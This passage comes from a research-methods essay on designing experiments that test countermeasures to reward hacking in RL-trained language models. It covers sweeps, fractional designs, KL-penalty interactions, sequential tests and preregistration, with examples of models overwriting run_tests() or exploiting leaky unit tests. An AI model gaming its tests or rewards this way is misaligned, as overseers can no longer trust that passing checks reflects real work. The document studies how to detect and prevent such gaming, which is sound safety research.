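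This reasoning works for random faults, but a bug in the code that counts hacks will make it miss the same kinds of hack with every seed. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, model an unreliable source as one that always errs in the same direction, and prove that under this model two sources with independent faults give stronger support than one source used twice. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, also find that the value of agreement depends on how one models unreliability. For reward hacking, this is a reason to change the hack detector as well as the algorithm, because a detector that overlooks a new form of hack will report success under both GRPO and PPO.

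Claveau and Grenier found another exception, in which the source stays the same and the prediction under test changes. In their example, the source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and each prediction has a 33% chance of being right if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A positive report on a second prediction lowers it to 67%, because two unlikely successes suggest that the source always gives positive reports. Likewise, if a countermeasure seems to succeed even under an algorithm where it had little chance, researchers should check the detector before concluding that the countermeasure works.

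With a shared source, testing one prediction twice was better than testing two in only 28% of the parameter combinations that Claveau and Grenier examined, and with independent sources in only 18%. They conclude that variety is a useful rule of thumb with exceptions. That seems right for training experiments too, as long as "variety" means more than using algorithms with different names.

Using small models to predict how a frontier model will behave raises a further difficulty. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) accepts Schupbach's account for experiments such as those on Brownian motion, but argues that it often fails when scientists infer something about the world from agreement among simulations. Suppose several epidemic models predict that an intervention would end an epidemic. The fact that it would end the epidemic cannot explain their agreement unless the models are also adequate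 for predicting this. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to an earlier paper by Harris, maintains that agreement can still raise confidence somewhat, but not to a high level unless the models' false assumptions are independent of one another.

Training nine configurations of Qwen3-4B is a real experiment on that model and can establish a good deal about it. For a model hundreds of times larger, the same runs are more like simulations. If small models are misleading because they find simpler hacks, all nine configurations will mislead in the same way, and a single run with a larger model could be worth more than eight of them.

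### Runs that could change a decision

Stronger evidence is not worth collecting if it would not change what anyone does. Ning and colleagues give a formula for the risk of choosing the worse of two options. If the true gap is Δ and the standard error of the measured gap is s, the chance of a wrong choice is Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected loss is Δ times that chance.

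Suppose a countermeasure has a true effect of 5 points, and a team will adopt it if the measured average is positive. With nine seeds in one configuration and a standard error of 10.5 points, the team wrongly rejects it 32% of the time and loses 1.6 points on average. With nine configurations, the figures are 14% and 0.7 points. If the true effect is 30 points, the team almost always makes the right decision with either design, so it has little reason to spend more on nine configurations.

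To see how much one test can be worth in a deployment decision, suppose a developer's countermeasure has worked under GRPO, but the developer will train a large model with another algorithm. The developer can rely on the countermeasure alone and lose $5 million if it fails to carry over, or pay $1 million for extra monitoring that prevents the loss. Relying on the countermeasure alone makes sense only if the chance that it carries over is above 80%. The developer puts that chance at 70%, so they would pay for the monitoring without further evidence.

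A test under the new algorithm, with the same pass rates of 0.9 and 0.4 as before, has a 75% chance of passing. A pass would raise the developer's confidence to 84%. The developer could then skip the monitoring and accept an expected loss of $800,000, which saves $200,000. The test is therefore worth 75% of $200,000, or $150,000. One more GRPO seed would raise confidence to only 71%. The developer would buy the monitoring whatever the result, so the seed is worth nothing for this decision. Ten more seeds would be worth about $8,000 together, since all ten would have to succeed to raise confidence above 80%.

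Whether the test is worth buying depends on its scale. A pair of runs at 16,000 GPU-hours each would cost about $305,000 at late-2026 prices, twice what the test is worth. A pair with Qwen3-4B costs less than $200, not counting set-up, but the small model's results may not predict the large model's well. If the small model passes 80% of the time when the countermeasure carries over and 60% of the time when it doesn't, a pass raises confidence that it carries over to only 76%, and the developer still buys the monitoring.

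The stakes of an exploratory paper are usually much lower. Researchers mostly need to decide whether an idea deserves more work, and a mistake may cost them a few hundred dollars in follow-up runs. Extra replication may not change their choice. In 18 of their tasks, Ning and colleagues compared choosing an idea from one program with choosing it from the average of five. Averaging five improved the result by 0.00 percentage points with one kind of agent and 0.14 with the other, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Those tasks involved small classification models, where a wrong choice has minor consequences. Choosing a countermeasure that fails completely in some configurations could have more serious ones.

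Other teams also make decisions based on a paper. If 20 teams each spend $5,000 building on a countermeasure that works only under GRPO, they waste $100,000. A $500 check by the original authors would be worth its cost to the field even if it had only a 1% chance of preventing this. But the authors would pay for the check and the other teams would benefit, so authors will tend to run too few. This is a good economic argument for requiring some replication, but a weaker one for requiring a full grid, because many of the grid's runs wouldn't change what those 20 teams do.

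## Targeted sensitivity sweeps

A sensitivity sweep is a small set of runs that varies chosen settings to test whether a conclusion changes. It takes much less compute than a full grid because it leaves out most combinations of settings, but it can miss effects that appear only in those combinations.

### One change at a time

The simplest sweep starts from an anchor, the configuration the team would have used anyway, and changes one setting at a time. Suppose the anchor is GRPO with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.01. The team trains five seeds in each of two arms at the anchor, then two seeds per arm in each of four configurations that differ from it by one setting.

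| Configuration | Algorithm | β | Seeds per arm | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | GRPO | 0.01 | 5 | 10 |
| New algorithm | Dr. GRPO | 0.01 | 2 | 4 |
| New algorithm | PPO | 0.01 | 2 | 4 |
| No KL penalty | GRPO | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Strong KL penalty | GRPO | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |

At 12 GPU-hours per run, the 26 runs take 312 GPU-hours. At the price Wong and colleagues paid, they would have cost about $1,070, compared with $3,700 for the 90-run grid. Both designs use three algorithms, so each also needs three rounds of tuning.

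The sweep covers five of the grid's nine configurations, leaving out PPO and Dr. GRPO at the two extreme values of β. A countermeasure could work under PPO at β = 0.01 and under GRPO at β = 0 but fail under PPO at β = 0, and these 26 runs would not reveal that failure.

With two seeds per arm, the team can also detect only large changes. If the countermeasure's effect varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between a departure and the anchor has a standard error of √(100/2 + 100/5), or 8.4 points. The team would then need a true difference of about 23 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Counting hacked runs is no better, since two clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

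False alarms are common too. If the countermeasure fails in 10% of runs in every configuration, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight treated runs in the departures will hack. A single failure is therefore a reason to run more seeds in that configuration, but it doesn't show that the setting matters. Five fresh seeds per arm would add about $410.

A departure can also produce no hacking, even in the untreated models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning, with different hyperparameters and mixes of exploits, in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. If the untreated models don't hack at β = 0.1, the team can't tell from the treated ones whether the countermeasure works there. It makes sense to run the untreated arm of each departure first. If no hacking appears,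 the team can report that and use the other two runs elsewhere.

Changing one setting at a time takes few runs but is somewhat inefficient. The four PPO runs don't help estimate the effect of β, whereas every run in a full grid helps estimate the effects of both settings. With 15 pairs of runs per algorithm, the grid compares two algorithms with a standard error of 3.7 points, and each of its runs provides about one and a half times as much information as a run in the one-at-a-time sweep.

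### Nine configurations for three settings

Fractional designs keep part of this advantage without running every combination. Testing three values each of the algorithm, β and the learning rate in all 27 combinations would take 54 runs, with one seed and two arms per combination, and cost about $2,220. The nine combinations in the table take 18 runs and cost about $740. "Tuned" means the best learning rate found for that algorithm.

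| Pair of runs | Algorithm | β | Learning rate | Improvement in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GRPO | 0 | Half of tuned | 30 points |
| 2 | GRPO | 0.01 | Tuned | 30 points |
| 3 | GRPO | 0.1 | Twice tuned | 30 points |
| 4 | PPO | 0 | Tuned | 0 points |
| 5 | PPO | 0.01 | Twice tuned | 30 points |
| 6 | PPO | 0.1 | Half of tuned | 30 points |
| 7 | Dr. GRPO | 0 | Twice tuned | 30 points |
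| 8 | Dr. GRPO | 0.01 | Half of tuned | 30 points |
| 9 | Dr. GRPO | 0.1 | Tuned | 30 points |

Each algorithm appears once with each β and once with each learning rate, and each β appears once with each learning rate. To estimate the main effect of the algorithm, meaning its average influence across the other settings, the team averages each algorithm's three pairs and compares the averages. The influence of β and the learning rate cancels out, provided the settings don't interact, meaning that the influence of one doesn't depend on the value of another.

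The last column gives an invented example of how an interaction can distort the averages. The countermeasure improves honest accuracy by 30 points everywhere except under PPO with no KL penalty, where it does nothing. The learning rate has no effect. Yet the average improvement is 20 points at the tuned learning rate and 30 points at the other two, because the one failing combination happened to use the tuned rate. The team would probably conclude that the learning rate caused the difference, when the cause was an interaction between the algorithm and β.

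More seeds would not fix this problem, which comes from the design. Nine results allow only eight independent comparisons. Estimating the main effects of three settings with three values each takes six, which leaves two, but the interaction between algorithm and β alone needs four.

A fractional design therefore works best for settings that probably act independently. If the team instead keeps the learning rate at its tuned value, the same nine pairs form a complete grid of algorithm and β, with one seed each. The team can then see the failure under PPO at β = 0, but would need more seeds to rule out bad luck.

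### Why the algorithm and β probably interact

The same β can have different effects in different training code. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so trainers estimate it from the tokens the model has just written. For one token, let ρ be the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. One common estimate, K1, is −log ρ, and another, K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both equal the true divergence on average.

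PPO usually subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that this choice changes the update. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and an 8B Llama model on mathematics with RLOO, using KL coefficients (β) from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Stable, and applies the intended penalty | Often unstable, and applies no penalty on average |
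| K3 | Partial or complete collapse | Stable, but applies a different penalty |

Sweeping β with K1 in the loss would be misleading, because K1's average effect on the update is zero at every β and it adds only noise. A team could try several values, reach the same conclusion each time, and report that the result is robust to the KL penalty even though no penalty was acting.

The two stable combinations also differed in accuracy. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions with the Qwen model, and by 16% and 4% with the Llama model. Shah and colleagues did not study hacking, but a small calculation suggests that the choice between the two combinations would affect it too.

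Suppose a single token decides whether the model overwrites the tests, and the reference model overwrites them in one of every thousand answers. When the trained model does so in 0.2% of answers, K1 in the reward pulls it back toward the reference about 1.4 times as hard as K3 in the loss with the same β. When it does so in half of its answers, the ratio is about 3.5. If a team runs PPO with one of these penalties and GRPO with the other, some of the difference it attributes to the algorithm will come from the penalty.

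*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that two ways of estimating the penalty produced similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence across values of β, in experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics. This is some reassurance for short runs. The paper attributes the similarity to the model staying close to the reference, and suggests that differences might appear in long runs.

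Teams can reduce the interaction by using the same KL estimate in the same place under every algorithm, which libraries such as Verl allow. They can also record the KL divergence each run reaches and pick values of β that bring the algorithms to similar distances from the reference model.

The effect of the KL penalty can also depend on the training system. Large runs often save time by training asynchronously, on answers generated with slightly outdated weights. Shah and colleagues found that a small KL penalty (β = 0.005) stabilized asynchronous training that was otherwise unstable. When they trained synchronously on fresh answers in a code-reasoning task, they got the best results with no penalty. A conclusion about β from a small synchronous run may therefore not hold in a large asynchronous one.

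### Drawing the settings at random

Another way to use 26 runs is to group them into 13 pairs and randomly draw settings for each pair. Both runs in a pair use the same settings, so the difference between them still measures the countermeasure's effect.

The argument for this comes from Bouthillier and colleagues, who wanted to compare learning methods reliably without retuning for every repeat. Their five tasks were classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied one source of randomness at a time, retraining each model 200 times for each source. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variance. The starting weights, which researchers vary most often, generally caused less than half as much, and repeating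 the tuning caused about as much as the starting weights did.

If tuning takes T trials, repeating the ideal procedure k times, with retuning each time, takes about k × T training runs. Tuning once and reusing the settings takes only k + T, but all the repeats then share any luck in the tuning. More repeats cannot average that luck out, just as more seeds cannot average out the influence of a shared configuration. Randomizing the other sources of variation makes the repeats less correlated without adding training runs.

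A hundred repeats with reused settings took 21 hours of computing, enough for only two ideal repeats. When everything except the tuning was randomized, those hundred were equivalent to between 2 and 100 ideal repeats, depending on the task. The gain per hour of computing therefore ranged from nothing to about fiftyfold.

Bouthillier and colleagues did not randomize the KL coefficient or the reinforcement-learning algorithm, so randomizing them to test countermeasures extends their method. If the effect varies by 10 points between configurations and by 10 points between seeds, 13 independently drawn pairs of runs estimate the average effect with a standard error of 3.9 points. The 26-run sweep around an anchor would have a standard error of at least 5.4 points, and probably more, because its five configurations are so similar.

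Random draws also let β take 13 values instead of three. Hacking can go from rare to dominant within a factor of two in β, so a sweep over 0, 0.01 and 0.1 could easily skip the values where a countermeasure matters most.

Drawing settings at random makes a failure harder to trace. If the countermeasure fails in three pairs, those pairs will differ from the other ten in several settings. Chance can also leave the algorithms unbalanced. With three algorithms and 13 independent draws, there is about an 11% chance that one algorithm appears at most once. It is better to assign the algorithms evenly and randomize the other settings.

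Later work has questioned the statistics more than the randomization. Bouthillier and colleagues found that scores on their tasks roughly followed a normal distribution, and they relied on this in their simulations. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) reports training four kinds of reinforcement-learning agent 30 times each to control a simulated hopping robot. The scores usually fell into several clusters. The outcomes in the run_tests() experiments also clustered, with most runs with a monitor either staying clean or hacking heavily. Statistical tests that assume a normal distribution fit such results poorly, especially with a handful of seeds.

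### Extremes first, and when to stop

A team can first test the settings most likely to break the countermeasure, then decide whether the others are worth running.

The low end is the obvious place to start a sweep of β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from a flawed reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so a countermeasure that works with no penalty will often work with a moderate one. If it works at both ends of the range, the team can reasonably skip the middle. If it works at only one end, the team can test a value in between and keep halving the interval.

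This shortcut assumes that the effect changes steadily in one direction, but it may not. Ono and colleagues' SignCert-PO method helped at β = 0.005 and 0.01 but not at 0.001, so a team that tried only the lowest value would have discarded a useful method. If a method fails at an extreme value, the team should therefore test it again nearer the middle.

Teams can also add seeds in batches and stop once the answer is clear, but this raises the false-positive rate of an ordinary significance test. If researchers check five times as the data accumulate and stop whenever p falls below 0.05, they will find a nonexistent effect about 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

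*AdaStop* corrects for this by dividing the permitted error among the checks. With a 5% error rate and six checks, each gets 0.83%. At each check, the method shuffles the labels on the runs and measures how often a shuffle produces a difference as large as the real one. It can also adjust for comparing several algorithms at once. Mathieu and colleagues advise that the number of seeds per batch times the maximum number of checks should be at least 30, although a clear difference ends the experiment much sooner. Five seeds per agent were enough to separate the algorithms SAC and PPO on one simulated robot, but 30 were not enough on another.

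Five seeds per arm is about the smallest useful batch for a reward-hacking experiment. If all five untreated runs hack and none of the treated runs do, the two-sided p-value is 0.0079, just low enough to pass the first of six checks. With four seeds per arm, the same perfect split gives 0.029, which fails that check, so the team has to run more seeds.

A newer approach lets researchers check results after every run, without scheduling the checks in advance. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains it as betting against a hypothesis. The bettor starts with $1 and makes bets that don't make money on average if the hypothesis is true. The wealth after each round is called an e-value, and a large one is evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so researchers can stop as soon as it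 reaches 20. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that such tests are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs used in clinical trials.

One can test the hypothesis that a countermeasure fails in at least half of all runs by betting on a failure rate of 10%. Each clean run multiplies the wealth by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each hacked run multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Six clean runs in a row multiply the starting wealth by 34, which is enough to reject the hypothesis. If one run is hacked, rejection takes nine runs in total. A conventional test with the number of runs fixed in advance would need five clean runs, so being able to stop at any time requires one extra run here.

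The runs may come from different configurations, but then reaching 20 would show only that the countermeasure works more than half the time in at least one of them. Six clean runs under GRPO followed by a failure under PPO still leave the wealth at about 7, even though they provide little evidence about PPO. A team that wants to judge each configuration needs a separate bet for each, with a stricter threshold if it plans to highlight whichever one succeeds.

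### Predicting long runs from short ones

Sweeps can also save compute by shortening the runs. In the largest public test of this, Khatri and colleagues tried to predict from part of a run how well a training recipe would eventually perform. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for mathematics, mostly with an eight-billion-parameter model.

The ScaleRL study started from a version of GRPO with DAPO's looser upper clipping limit and no KL penalty. It changed one component at a time in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, a length chosen partly because some variants became unstable beyond it. It then combined the best choices into the ScaleRL recipe and ran leave-one-out experiments, each of which returned one component to its original version and used 16,000 GPU-hours.

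Every 100 steps, they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems held out from training. To these measurements they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The researchers skipped roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress was less regular, and fitted the curve to the data up to 8,000. The extrapolated curve closely matched the second half of the leave-one-out runs. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run also predicted the next 50,000 well.

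Three ScaleRL runs that differed only by chance had ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and the researchers adopted a margin of error of 0.02. Those runs are weak evidence for judging other recipes, since an unstable recipe may vary more.

Some methods that were ahead early fell behind later. With 768 answers per batch, ScaleRL had a fitted ceiling of 0.610 and a C_mid, the compute needed for half the eventual gain, of about 2,500 GPU-hours. With 2,048 answers, the ceiling rose to 0.645 and C_mid to about 10,900 GPU-hours. By the fitted curves, the small-batch run had made 79% of its eventual gain at 5,000 GPU-hours and the large-batch run 21%. Comparing raw scores at that point would have favored the small batch, despite its lower ceiling.

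The study also shows how much the effect of changing one setting depends on the starting recipe. Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe, but removing the 32-bit computation from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference. Similarly, two alternative losses clearly beat DAPO's in early experiments, but putting DAPO's loss into ScaleRL gave about the same ceiling, with somewhat slower learning.

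Adding one configuration far from the anchor, such as PPO with β at zero, gives the 26-run sweep a cheap check for interactions between settings. The four extra runs cost about $165. If the settings act independently, the countermeasure's effect should change there by the sum of the changes seen with PPO alone and with β at zero alone. With two seeds per arm, the check has a standard error of about 13 points, so it would detect only a severe interaction.

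### Whether a curve can predict hacking

ScaleRL's curves describe steady improvement at solving math problems without hacking, whereas hacking emerged much more abruptly in the run_tests() experiments. A curve fitted to the reward before the model learned to hack would predict a plateau at the level the model could reach without hacking. If the curve were fitted afterwards, researchers would mistake hacks for progress unless they checked the answers separately.

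Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that such curves don't predict breakdowns. Their baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours and a standard GRPO recipe after about 6,000. Several runs with another loss, GSPO, collapsed partway through for reasons the researchers could not find. The share of answers cut off for exceeding the length limit often gave better warning. When it was 10–15%, training usually deteriorated afterward.

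The equivalent for reward hacking is to track how often the model hacks. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a hack by the same factor at every step, and takes the hack rate from 0.1% to 50% in 100 steps. At step 50 the rate is about 3%, which hardly affects the average reward but amounts to about eight hacks in a batch of 256. The logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line, so a team could extend the line to predict when the hack will become common. Real growth is less regular, and a team can't predict from any curve when a model will discover a new hack.

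The same arithmetic shows why short runs make some countermeasures look more effective than they are. A countermeasure that halves the growth rate of the log-odds would hold hacking to 3% at step 100, compared with 50% without it, but hacking would still reach 50% by step 200 and about 97% by step 300. A higher KL coefficient or a lower learning rate can delay hacking in this way, so a sweep that gives every configuration the same short run will not show whether each one prevents hacking or only delays it.

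A team can lengthen the treated runs without using more GPU-hours by stopping the sweep's 13 untreated runs at step 100, if hacking has clearly taken over in them by then and the team doesn't need their final accuracy. This frees 78 GPU-hours, enough to extend all 13 treated runs from 200 steps to 300.

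## Preregistered key ablations

Preregistration limits the choices researchers can make after seeing the results. Before collecting data, they write a dated plan that fixes the tests, the thresholds and how they will interpret each outcome. Unlike a sensitivity sweep, which saves compute by leaving out runs, preregistration doesn't change the number of runs. A team with a small budget can limit the plan to a few key ablations, which are runs that remove or change one component to measure its effect.

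### Choosing after the results are in

Even a small study offers many results to choose from. Suppose a team tests a countermeasure at three values of the KL coefficient (β) and scores each model at three checkpoints. The countermeasure does nothing, and each of the nine measured improvements has a standard error of 5 points. If the nine were independent, the best would average 7.4 points, and at least one would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate 37% of the time. (Checkpoints from one run share a seed, so the real figures would be somewhat lower.)

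Suppose the team names one of the nine comparisons in advance, and this comparison would detect a real effect 80% of the time. If it passes, the odds that the countermeasure works increase by a factor of 0.80/0.05 = 16. If the team instead picks the best of the nine after seeing the results, a pass increases the odds by a factor of at most 1/0.37, or 2.7. Starting from even odds, the same training runs justify 94% confidence that the countermeasure works in the first case and at most 73% in the second.

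The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of checkpoint. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, a LessWrong post, describes a single GRPO run on school mathematics that looks like a success, a failure or a reversal depending on how one measures it. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect.

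Vaccaro's experiments cost cents to repeat, so researchers can keep running new versions until one works. That is expensive when each training run costs about $80. But rescoring saved models with another metric costs almost nothing, so a team that can't afford a full grid can still try different metrics until one works.

Preregistered studies usually label a result confirmatory if the researchers fixed the analysis before seeing the data, and exploratory if they chose it afterwards. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) adds a third label, post hoc, for new interpretations of confirmatory data. Exploratory results can be true and important, but their p-values don't account for the other analyses the researchers tried or might have tried.

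### A study of leaky tests

The fullest example in this field concerns tests that accept some wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, each with about three tests. A program earned the reward in the leaky arm by passing these tests, and in the hardened arm by passing a different set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Wrong programs that passed the MBPP tests looked like honest attempts, unlike the programs that overwrite run_tests().

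Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO for 400 steps, with the KL coefficient β at 0 and five seeds per arm. Only the reward differed between the two arms. The main question was whether the leaky reward would make the model worse at 292 tasks it had not trained on.

Zhang used a non-inferiority test to check whether the leak was harmless. An ordinary significance test could not show this, because a study with too few seeds will also find no significant difference. The non-inferiority test starts from the hypothesis that the leaky arm is worse by at least 1.5 percentage points, a margin Zhang set before collecting any pilot data. It rejects that hypothesis only if the 95% upper bound on the gap falls below the margin.

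The hardened arm finished 0.20 points ahead, with an upper bound of 0.75, so the leaky arm passed. Five other ways of calculating the bound gave values from 0.70 to 1.07. If the margin had been 1 point, the verdict would have depended on which calculation Zhang used, so researchers have to fix both the margin and the method in advance.

The margin was fixed in advance, but it was generous. Training improved the models by only about 2 points over all 292 tasks, so the leaky arm could have lost nearly three quarters of that gain and stayed within the margin. The measured bound is more reassuring because it rules out a loss of more than about a third of the gain.

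Before training, Zhang also ran an audit that took little compute, sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting how many passed the short tests but failed the longer ones. The results predicted well where training would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks, or 0.79 after allowing for difficulty. On the tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers failed the longer tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

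Zhang then registered the same design for two more model families before any of their data existed, and designated one model, deepseek-coder-1.3b, as the test of whether the findings replicated. That model met all three criteria. The correlation with the audit was 0.81 in deepseek-coder-1.3b and 0.70 in the other model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Because 400 steps might have been too few for the model to learn to exploit the leak, Zhang registered another experiment with fresh 800-step runs of both new families, using three seeds per arm. Exploitation, measured as the share of groups in which every rewarded answer was wrong, did not clearly rise in any of the 12 runs. For the DeepSeek model, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, it would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time.

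Zhang never varied the algorithm or β, so these results don't show what would happen with other settings. In 12–14% of the groups where any program passed the short tests, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. Dr. GRPO gives less weight than GRPO does to groups where nearly all programs pass or nearly all fail, so it might have produced a different trend. In the DeepSeek model, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong fell during the 400-step runs, and a KL penalty could have slowed that fall.

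### Failed checks and a reversed result

The plan needed two major revisions, and Zhang published the history of both. The first version required a manual check, before the main runs, that programs labelled as wrong were wrong. Zhang cancelled the check because 8 of 24 verdicts depended on faults in the tests. A replacement check also failed, when closer inspection overturned 6 of 20 verdicts. Zhang later calculated from figures already in the plan that the replacement had about a 1% chance of passing.

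The second version of the plan replaced the samples with an examination of every wrongly rewarded program, 2,821 for the Qwen model. It also allowed a new check only if a published calculation showed that sound labels would have at least an 80% chance of passing it. Both failures came before Zhang had seen any results on the main question, so the changes could not have favoured a particular answer to it. The third version registered the two additional families.

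The share of programs counted as genuinely wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as Zhang refined the rules for excusing programs that had failed because of faulty tests. In one task, a bug in the reference solution made 48 of the 102 longer tests require wrong answers. Zhang labels the share as exploratory, and readers can see from the published record how much it depended on the rules.

Another exploratory result did not replicate in a second model family. On 47 unseen tasks that the audit had marked as leaky, the hardened Qwen models finished 1.60 points ahead of the leaky ones, with almost no difference on the other 81 MBPP tasks. This looked like real damage to the leaky models on the tasks where one would expect it. In the DeepSeek model, however, the leaky arm finished 1.39 points ahead on such tasks. The Llama result was in the same direction as Qwen's but too weak to settle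 the question.

The Qwen result also depended on how Zhang defined a leaky task. Zhang repeated the analysis with all 106 workable definitions, varying the thresholds and whether to leave out tasks that the untrained model could not solve, and 104 gave a positive result. The original definition ranked 43rd by strength of evidence, so Zhang had not picked the most favorable one. Zhang then repeated the whole search on randomly shuffled data to see how often chance alone would produce evidence as strong. Correcting for the search raised the p-value to about 0.09 with two kinds of shuffle and 0.39 with a third.

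Even these p-values are probably too low, because they account for the choice of definition but not of checkpoint or outcome. The agreement among 104 definitions is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because each one regroups the same tasks and ten trained models. The reversal in DeepSeek is more informative because it came from new models.

### The smallest p-value five seeds can give

Zhang paired the two arms by seed, which limits how small an exact p-value can be. If the arms don't really differ, each pair is equally likely to favour either one. Five pairs can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and only one has all five favouring the hardened arm. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/32, or 0.031, however large the effect. The Qwen results on the leaky tasks reached this minimum because all five pairs favoured the hardened arm.

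| Pairs of seeds | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six pairs. A team that plans three one-sided tests and divides the 5% equally among them also needs six, because each test then has a threshold of 0.0167.

The lowest possible p-value depends on the test as well as on the number of runs. If the seeds in the two arms are unrelated, Fisher's exact test on five runs per arm can give a p-value as low as 0.004. A team that chose its test after seeing the results could reduce its p-value almost eightfold without training another model, so the plan has to name the test.

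### A preregistered test of a countermeasure

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) preregistered a study of the run_tests() problem. They started from a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its answers and trained it for 40 more steps. In both main arms, they ran the real tests on about a third of the answers that had passed the weak check. A caught hack earned a reward of −2.5, an honest failure earned 0.5, and a pass earned 3.5.

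The arms differed only in which groups the researchers checked first. In one arm, they started with the groups in which the fewest answers had passed, where a hack gets the largest advantage. In the other, they checked groups in random order. Over the last ten steps, hacking was below 0.2% in all three seeds in the first arm and between 36% and 52% in the second.

Before 16 of their runs, the researchers recorded a prediction that hacking would end either below 2% or above 10%. Thirteen predictions held, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds. The researchers also published predictions that failed more clearly. For example, they expected a more elaborate checking rule to work better than the simple one, but hacking was 48% with the elaborate rule and 31% with the simple rule.

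One of their ablations is directly relevant to the choice of algorithm. The model could cheat on an arithmetic puzzle by changing the target number, and a countermeasure checked 28% of passing answers at random, with a very large penalty for each caught hack. Hacking ended at 0.82% without division by the standard deviation and at 19.06% with it. This matches the arithmetic for an unreliable monitor, since the division cancels most of the extra penalty. The comparison has only one seed per version. Checking the groups with the fewest passes worked with or without the division, so the algorithm seems to matter for some countermeasures but not others.

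### A one-page plan

The plan below is for a team that wants to rely on a cheap monitor that catches only about 40% of hacks. The team hopes a heavy penalty will make up for the hacks it misses.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | The penalty stops Qwen3-4B from overwriting run_tests() without a large loss of honest accuracy |
| Anchor configuration | Dr. GRPO, β = 0.05, 200 steps, with the monitor and penalty size fixed after the pilot |
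| Runs at the anchor | Five with the penalty, five untreated and five with the loophole closed, none using a pilot seed |
| Primary outcome | The number of hacked runs, meaning those in which over 5% of answers to unseen problems overwrite run_tests() at step 200 |
| Primary test | One-sided Fisher's exact test at 5%, penalty against untreated, with different seeds in the two arms |
| Accuracy test | The 95% upper bound on the loss compared with the closed loophole must be under 5 points, with these two arms paired by seed |
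| Algorithm change | GRPO, with three treated and three untreated runs |
| β change | β = 0, with three treated and three untreated runs |
| Reading of each change | It passes if no treated run hacks and fails if two or three do. If one does, the team adds two treated runs, and both must stay clean. At least two untreated runs must hack, or the change is not a test |
| Stopping rule | Every run continues to step 200, and the team adds no others. It repeats a run only after a machine failure, with the same seed. A treated run that collapses counts as hacked |

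GRPO is the algorithm change most likely to overturn this claim, because it can cancel most of a heavy penalty. The plan lowers β to zero rather than raising it, because at a high β the untreated model might not hack at all. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger KL penalty reduced hacking largely by preventing useful learning, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The plan includes the accuracy test because a countermeasure could also suppress hacking by stopping the model from learning.

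The team should calculate beforehand what these rules can detect. The primary test passes if hacked runs split 5–0, 5–1 or 4–0 between the untreated and treated arms. If the difference in accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, a countermeasure that doesn't actually lower accuracy passes the accuracy test about 90% of the time. Under the rule for each change, a countermeasure that fails in 10% of runs has a 93% chance of passing. That chance falls to 22% if it fails in half of runs, and to 1% if it fails in 80%.

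The team also writes its conclusions in advance:

| Result | Sentence the team may publish |
|---|---|
| The primary test fails | "We did not show that the penalty reduces hacking." |
| The primary test passes but the accuracy test fails | "The penalty reduced hacking but may cost 5 points of accuracy or more." |
| Both tests and both changes pass | "The penalty reduced hacking on this task under Dr. GRPO, and the result held under GRPO and without a KL penalty." |
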